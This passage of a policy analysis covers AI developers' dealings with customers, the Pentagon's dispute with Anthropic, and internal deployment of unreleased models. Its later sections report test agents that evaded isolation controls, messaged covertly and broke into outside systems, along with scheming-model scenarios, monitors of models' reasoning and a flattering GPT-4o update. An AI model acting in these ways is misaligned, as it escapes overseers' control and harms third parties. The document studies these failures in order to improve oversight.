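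The largest suppliers have also bought shares in more than one developer. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for roughly 5 per cent of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a supplier doesn't need to care much which developer wins, but it would lose sales if they all slowed down.

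### Customers can leave but not vote

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which is less than a sixth of what it owes its suppliers in the year after September.

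Large businesses have considerable power over Anthropic because they can move their work to a competitor. If a company that spends $100 million a year on Claude moved half its work, Anthropic would lose $50 million a year in revenue. About 208,000 people paying $20 a month would have to cancel to have the same effect. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move businesses into multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending, in exchange for lower prices. These contracts make it harder for customers to leave.

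Leaving is also harder for customers than the contracts suggest. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini were 37 and 32 per cent. Many of the companies using Claude had apparently put up with the interruptions, perhaps because they had built their work around it or thought it was better.

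Individual consumers spend less, but they can embarrass a company in public. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The first protest kept GPT-4o available for six months. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

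### Whether customers reward safety

If customers preferred safer models, companies could make money by being careful and would need less supervision. Customers do prefer them to some extent, since no business wants a model that leaks its data or deletes its files. The boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal may also have helped persuade the company to renegotiate parts of the deal.

GPT-4o's history is less encouraging. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model flatter users and agree with their bad ideas. Users had liked the update in trials, and OpenAI withdrew it only after public complaints. Lawsuits filed later that year alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and self-harm. People who campaigned to bring the model back valued its warmth, which was hard to separate from the behaviour described in the lawsuits.

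Some customers pay for uses that a developer has forbidden. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. The estimate suggests that strict enforcement would be expensive, though it does not show how serious the violations were.

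Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting other people. A bank may reject a model that gives its staff wrong figures, but it gains almost nothing if the developer spends another month checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If the developer charges more to cover that work, the bank can save money by choosing a less careful competitor.

A good test would compare two models of similar price and quality after one developer had a serious safety failure. The third quarter of 2026 came close to providing one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident that July, yet Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. He attributed this to the quality of Anthropic's models and customers' problems with its data retention, not to safety. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had similar incidents that summer, so customers who cared about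 safety had no obviously better alternative.

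## How governments direct AI companies as buyers, owners and security authorities

A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from a competitor, as any business can. It can also own part of a company, and it has security powers that no other customer has, such as the power to ban a supplier from defence work or to force a company to fill its orders. In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use both powers against Anthropic, and the resulting lawsuits produced an unusually full public record.

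### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual rules so that the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

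These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking those requests. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for warfare without human supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the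 Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no other supplier had ever raised them or would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

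OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The contract wording OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes, although OpenAI said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After protests by staff and customers, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards OpenAI had announced were "safety theater". Google accepted "any lawful purpose" terms in April.

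The Pentagon therefore got most of what it wanted by buying from Anthropic's competitors. As a buyer, it had little power over Anthropic itself. Its agreement with Anthropic could have paid at most $200 million, an amount the company was earning about every 26 hours by the third quarter of 2026.

### From a lost contract to a blacklist

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers its models run on.

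More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

The formal designations that followed on 3 March were narrower, covering only the military's own systems and the work contractors do for it. The Pentagon justified them in a four-page memo by one of Hegseth's deputies, Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

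The day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The D.C. Circuit decided the second case in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny summarises the opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

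| | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
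| Effect | Designation and wider boycott set aside | Exclusion stays in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under Section 3252. The evidence showed that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

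The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law as covering even a supplier with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, the military would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic would train. Katsas said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

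The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit attributed them to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The timing does not show which was the reason, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The refusal is a plausible reason for removing Claude from military systems, but a poor explanation for the wider boycott, which would have punished companies for using Claude in work unrelated to defence. Hegseth announced that boycott in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

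Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every developer trains new versions of its own models, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that refused a term the Pentagon called essential.

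On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

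The California case may not be over either. In April the government appealed an earlier order by Lin that temporarily blocked its measures, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it can't stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other work. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that, a week after Lin's judgment, Michael insisted Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right, because her judgment did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. The Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

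Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the narrower exclusion, and the company listed its shares in November. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion in April, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A small company that sold mainly to the military might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

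### Who should set limits on military use

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and that soldiers can't plan an operation around software if its maker may object. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic had offered this as a concession, but to a commander it would look like asking a supplier for permission. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the military's business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vendor that takes the business and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

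The Pentagon also has trouble checking what it buys. A government lawyer told Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The military tests each new version of Claude before using it, but a test might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

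Anthropic replied that it had never tried to choose the military's operations. It had sold a product, said openly what the product was not for, and offered to withdraw if the buyer disagreed. Manufacturers routinely do this, and a supplier that states its limits in a contract seems less likely to sabotage its product than one that resentfully agrees to everything. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

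Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Its objection to autonomous warfare was largely that Claude would make mistakes, and the company that trained Claude is well placed to judge that. Its objection to surveillance was partly that the law is out of date, and in a democracy a legislature should decide that. However, the alternative on offer was an "all lawful uses" clause, not a decision by Congress. Under such a clause, the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and the supplier may never learn their conclusions.

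### The request to pause cryptography research

Governments can also put pressure on companies over research they have not tried to sell. In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

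Days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause. The companies may have refused, or they may have agreed to part of the request without saying so.

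If the report is accurate, this is one of the few known cases of a government trying to stop work inside an AI company before the company released anything. It was a request, and no legal order is known. Anthropic still had reason to take it seriously, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company nine months earlier.

A pause could protect the public by giving everyone time to replace vulnerable systems before criminals or hostile states found the same weaknesses. The NSA has mixed interests because it protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and little-known weaknesses help it spy. On 2 December it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer standards, which suggests it took the defensive problem seriously. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer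 Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### Governments as shareholders

Several governments have invested in American developers through state-linked funds. Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in that round and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has backed Anthropic and xAI.

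These stakes give the funds little formal control. No outside investor can outvote Anthropic's founders, and the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors. A fund's influence is more likely to come from money it has not yet invested. Wired reported in July 2025 that Amodei had warned staff in a memo that the hope of future funding could give Gulf investors "soft power" over Anthropic. He also thought the investment would probably enrich dictators, but concluded that Anthropic should seek it because staying at the frontier without it would be much harder.

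The US government's best-known shareholding in the sector is in the chipmaker Intel rather than a frontier developer. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. Such an arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve exports it restricts on security grounds.

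### State influence over Chinese developers

China's government has more formal ways to influence a private developer. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. Public AI services must follow rules on political content, and many need to register with regulators before launch. The state also uses small shareholdings with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now develops the Doubao models. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which an ordinary 1 per cent shareholding would not carry.

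Informal government pressure may matter more than ownership. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into technical problems, went back to Nvidia's chips for training and released the model late. If the report is right, the government changed the company's plans without owning any of it.

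In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that developers had already made public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials therefore learn of a developer's foreign plans early enough to discourage them.

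The US and Chinese governments both restrict exports and pressure private developers. They differ most in how far a company can resist. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the defence secretary, won part of its case in court and then raised money from the public. A Chinese developer that openly defied the military would have no realistic prospect of the same outcome. China's government is therefore harder to resist, but its officials don't necessarily direct most of what developers do, because many decisions about models are too technical or too minor for them to care about.

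### Whether a government's goals are the public's

Hegseth wrote that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces. An elected government has a better claim to represent the public than a company's founders. But officials are also agents, in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and may pursue goals the public does not share. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which served them more than it served voters.

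Different parts of a government also want different things, which can make its goal for an AI company about as hard to identify as the company's own. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its claim that Anthropic threatened national security, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model. The press reported that the NSA had begun using the model.

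A government also answers at most to its own citizens, while an accident with AGI could harm people everywhere. Fear of a foreign rival can make a government favor speed over caution. If Anthropic's staff were using a half-tested model, a military customer might press for access to it rather than ask them to stop. But the request to pause cryptography research shows that security officials will sometimes ask for restraint when they see a specific danger. Few ordinary customers would have the knowledge or the motive to do so.

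### What secrecy hides

The public knows a lot about the Anthropic dispute because the company sued. Even Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it went to court. Companies that accept the Pentagon's terms leave no such court record. OpenAI has published only parts of its contract, and staff at OpenAI and Google cannot tell the public how the military uses their models on classified networks.

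This biases the evidence towards open conflict. Most government influence probably comes through a phone call, a briefing or a contract term that the company accepts without complaint. The cryptography request became public only through a press report. A similar request to a more compliant company might leave no public trace.

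## Research and models that outsiders do not see

A company can keep a model out of public view without any government asking it to. Outsiders know about Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" only because the company disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. Anthropic said its staff were using the model heavily to write code, generate data and carry out tasks autonomously. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

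### How internal use escapes checks tied to release

Many outside checks start when a company releases a model, so they may never apply to internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization".

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and gives it to its engineers that week, while the safety team is still testing it. The engineers use it to write code and produce training data for a successor. By June the successor is better, so the company releases the successor and retires the March model without ever releasing it.

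The March model may never get a system card, because companies usually publish those with a release. OpenAI's safety committee could not use its clearest power, which is to halt a release. No customers would complain about the model's faults, and no independent researchers would probe it. European law may not help either, because the EU's AI Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. In June, outsiders get to test a model that the March model helped to build. If the March model put errors into the June model's training data, outsiders could discover them only through their effects on the June model.

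### AI that helps to build AI

Stix and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledged that they had little direct evidence of how companies used their unreleased models. They relied largely on what executives had disclosed or predicted. Google had disclosed that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months.

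They inferred that companies would have a growing reason to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so the first company to automate their work could pull further ahead of its rivals and would then have less reason to share the models it used.

AI now does much more of this work than it did in 2025. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies", and Anthropic said in its October 2026 share filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This estimate is less reliable than the figure for code because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

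Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could go badly. In one, a company unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As it works, the model gains computing power and access without anyone noticing. In the other, people remain in control of the model, but internal progress becomes so fast that the company gains enormous power before governments know about it, and could use that power to undermine democratic institutions. The second scenario can happen even if the model behaves as intended, so better safety testing would not prevent it.

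They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most, the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly include internal use. This suggests that regulators may not always need new laws to cover internal use, although courts may not accept that reading. There is precedent in other industries, where rules on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals restrict what happens inside the laboratory, long before anyone sells a product.

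Under their proposals, companies would test a model for scheming before staff use it, limit who may use it, and set up two internal bodies to supervise its use. They would also give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use begins, and plan with governments for emergencies. The proposals' main weakness is that they are addressed to the companies, since a chief executive who voluntarily creates an oversight body can usually overrule or abolish it.

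### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and who knew

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal research model that, according to CyberScoop, only a few OpenAI staff used. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and testing got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated without permission, and broke into OpenAI and Hugging Face systems.

The table combines information from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

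| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the agents' messages | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the messages |
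| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

OpenAI made its worst mistake in early July, when the tests resumed after the leaders of the response had fixed only the problems they knew about. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the agents communicating almost six weeks earlier. Within days of the restart, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

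Accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI came to understand what had happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, write that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after a July audit. OpenAI describes the alert of 19 July and the investigation that followed, which is probably what the panel meant by an audit. Either way, the warning signs went unexplained for nearly eight weeks. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate about the attack until around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies.

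On-call staff made the only recorded decision to continue despite a warning, and nothing in these accounts shows an executive overruling a safety team. But OpenAI had left important protections out of the tests. It already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. This fits some staff's complaint that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it made that estimate after learning what to look for. It also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make its models' attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer in the same kind of test, so in this respect the model inside the company was more dangerous than the one its customers used.

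OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's search through its old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500.

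Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. They did not have to break out of anything, so the incidents are weaker evidence that the models would defy a restriction and stronger evidence that Anthropic did not know what was happening in its own tests.

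The first search was also incomplete, missing a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling files for the evaluator METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The search eventually covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Both companies found these cases late but disclosed them quickly, which suggests poor monitoring more than a cover-up. Meta has reported a similar case, but these reports can't show how common such incidents are, because a company that has reported none may not have looked.

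The known cases are also unrepresentative. An organisation may notice and complain when a model breaks into its systems, but nobody outside can notice when a model misbehaves only inside its developer's network. OpenAI's agents had been doing that for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The known cases also come from cybersecurity tests in which the companies had deliberately removed safeguards, so they provide little evidence of what a model like Model 2 does when engineers give it ordinary work.

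### Models that companies may never release

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

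OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of staff. But there is good public evidence that the companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

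Some insiders would keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit only through narrower products. This would stop strangers from using those models to plan an attack. OpenAI chose a compromise for Astra and planned to release it broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

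Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor. Patel compares keeping such a model inside the company to deciding that a pit bull is unsafe for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. Patel would require companies to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

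This argument works well for a model that its developers can't control, which could do more damage on the company's research computers than in a customer's chat window. It works less well for a model that obeys its users. A few hundred vetted engineers are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, but some of a billion members of the public might. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch that request would also miss a model sabotaging its successor. That is plausible, but the two tasks may need different monitors.

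Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Before a company releases a model, it has to build safeguards, consult lawyers and add skills such as making slides, none of which speeds up its research. It may also fear a public backlash if new models replace workers. Anthropic does have a reason to release strong models, since it needs growing sales to pay its computing bills. But it could pay them by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for its own research, as long as its rivals' public models were no better than the one it sold.

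Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The rule is experimental, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that, by Patel's account, Amodei suggested as a starting point for a law. The rule also covers only one kind of internal use, so engineers could still use the partly tested model for other work on the first day.

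### Why companies keep things secret

Secrecy can hide a company's caution as well as its carelessness. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, but Lotz could report this only because Amodei chose to reveal it. In his September essay on pacing AI development, Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

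The most ordinary reason for keeping research private is to protect trade secrets. A training method that cost $1 billion to discover might cost a rival very little to copy, and even learning that an approach worked could save the rival months.

Security can also justify silence, since publicly describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That reason usually weakens once someone fixes the flaw, while the commercial reason for keeping a trade secret lasts until competitors catch up.

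Legal risk gives companies a reason to hide even facts that would not help a rival or an attacker. An honest written account of a mistake could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event two days after the company admitted its involvement, saying it was still investigating. He may have been cautious for legal reasons, or OpenAI may not have known the answers yet.

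Embarrassment is the hardest reason for secrecy to detect, because no company gives it. It is easiest to suspect when a fact would help neither attackers nor competitors. OpenAI did publish one such fact, that a team had noticed the agents' messages in May, five weeks after its first announcement. An outsider who is told only that something is confidential usually can't tell which reason applies, and often more than one does.

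Some of this secrecy protects the public. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, gave defenders time to act by withholding the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Secrecy about capabilities may slow a race, because rivals can't copy what they don't know about. Staff may also report their mistakes more readily if they don't expect those mistakes to become public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases Anthropic's strategy partly on openness. Anthropic hopes that other developers will adopt the safety methods it publishes and that its risk analyses will help the public oversee AI. Both hopes depend on Anthropic disclosing the methods and analyses.

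Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to keep some secrecy and some openness. A company would record each important decision, and could classify the record's contents but never its existence. If staff had been using a half-tested, unreleased model since March, the company could disclose this, along with who had approved it and whether anyone had objected, without revealing how it trained the model or what the model could do. The disclosure would give an attacker nothing useful, but competitors would learn that a new model existed, which might make them hurry.

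A company can also show the details to a few outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI, which kept the right to redact what they published.

### When the board does not know either

None of these reasons justifies hiding a serious incident from a company's own directors, who owe the company a duty of loyalty. But directors can also be left out unintentionally. News of what OpenAI's team saw in May did not reach the leaders handling the July security incident, so it probably did not reach the board's safety committee through them.

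Suppose a warning has to pass from researchers to security staff, then to the heads of security, the chief executive and the committee. If 80 per cent of serious warnings get through each of these four handovers, the committee will hear about only 41 per cent of them, even if nobody in the chain is dishonest. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue, for example, may have thought there was nothing worth reporting.

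Secrecy makes each handover of a warning less reliable. Only a few people may know that an internal research model exists, so fewer people can recognise a warning about it. Staff may not know which colleagues or directors they are allowed to tell. The small team that the National Security Agency reportedly wanted for cryptography research could have had the same problem.

A planned release normally gives managers a reason to brief the people who oversee them. Anthropic, for example, has reported to its trust before a release. If the company never plans to release a model, there is no release date to prompt a report, so someone has to decide to tell the trustees about it.

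A direct line from the testing teams to the committee would replace four handovers with one. It would also bring the committee many false alarms, which part-time directors are badly placed to sort, so the line would need a rule about which alerts qualify. In its August account, OpenAI describes new rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond, but does not say when anyone must tell the board.

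## What laws, auditors and evaluators can find out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It requires large frontier developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors might then learn about a half-tested model that managers had never mentioned.

SB 53 also gives state officials some information that the public doesn't get. The table compares the main outside checks on American developers in December 2026.

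| Check | Who looks | What they may see | Whom they tell | Whether they can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Safety frameworks and incident reports; in California, also summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly other officials; the companies publish the frameworks | No, but states can seek fines |
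| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, and the model itself on request | Mostly other officials | Yes, on the European market |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal investigators | Documents and testimony they demand | A court, if they bring a case | Only through a settlement or court order |
| White House accord | Auditors whom each company hires | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | No |
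| METR at Anthropic | A small team of evaluators | Much of what an employee can see | The public, after any redactions | No |

### State disclosure laws

SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Their safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

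A developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. If staff started using a half-tested model in March, the state might hear about it in June, when a better model could have replaced it. The state would learn only what the company had assessed, and it could not order the company to stop using the model.

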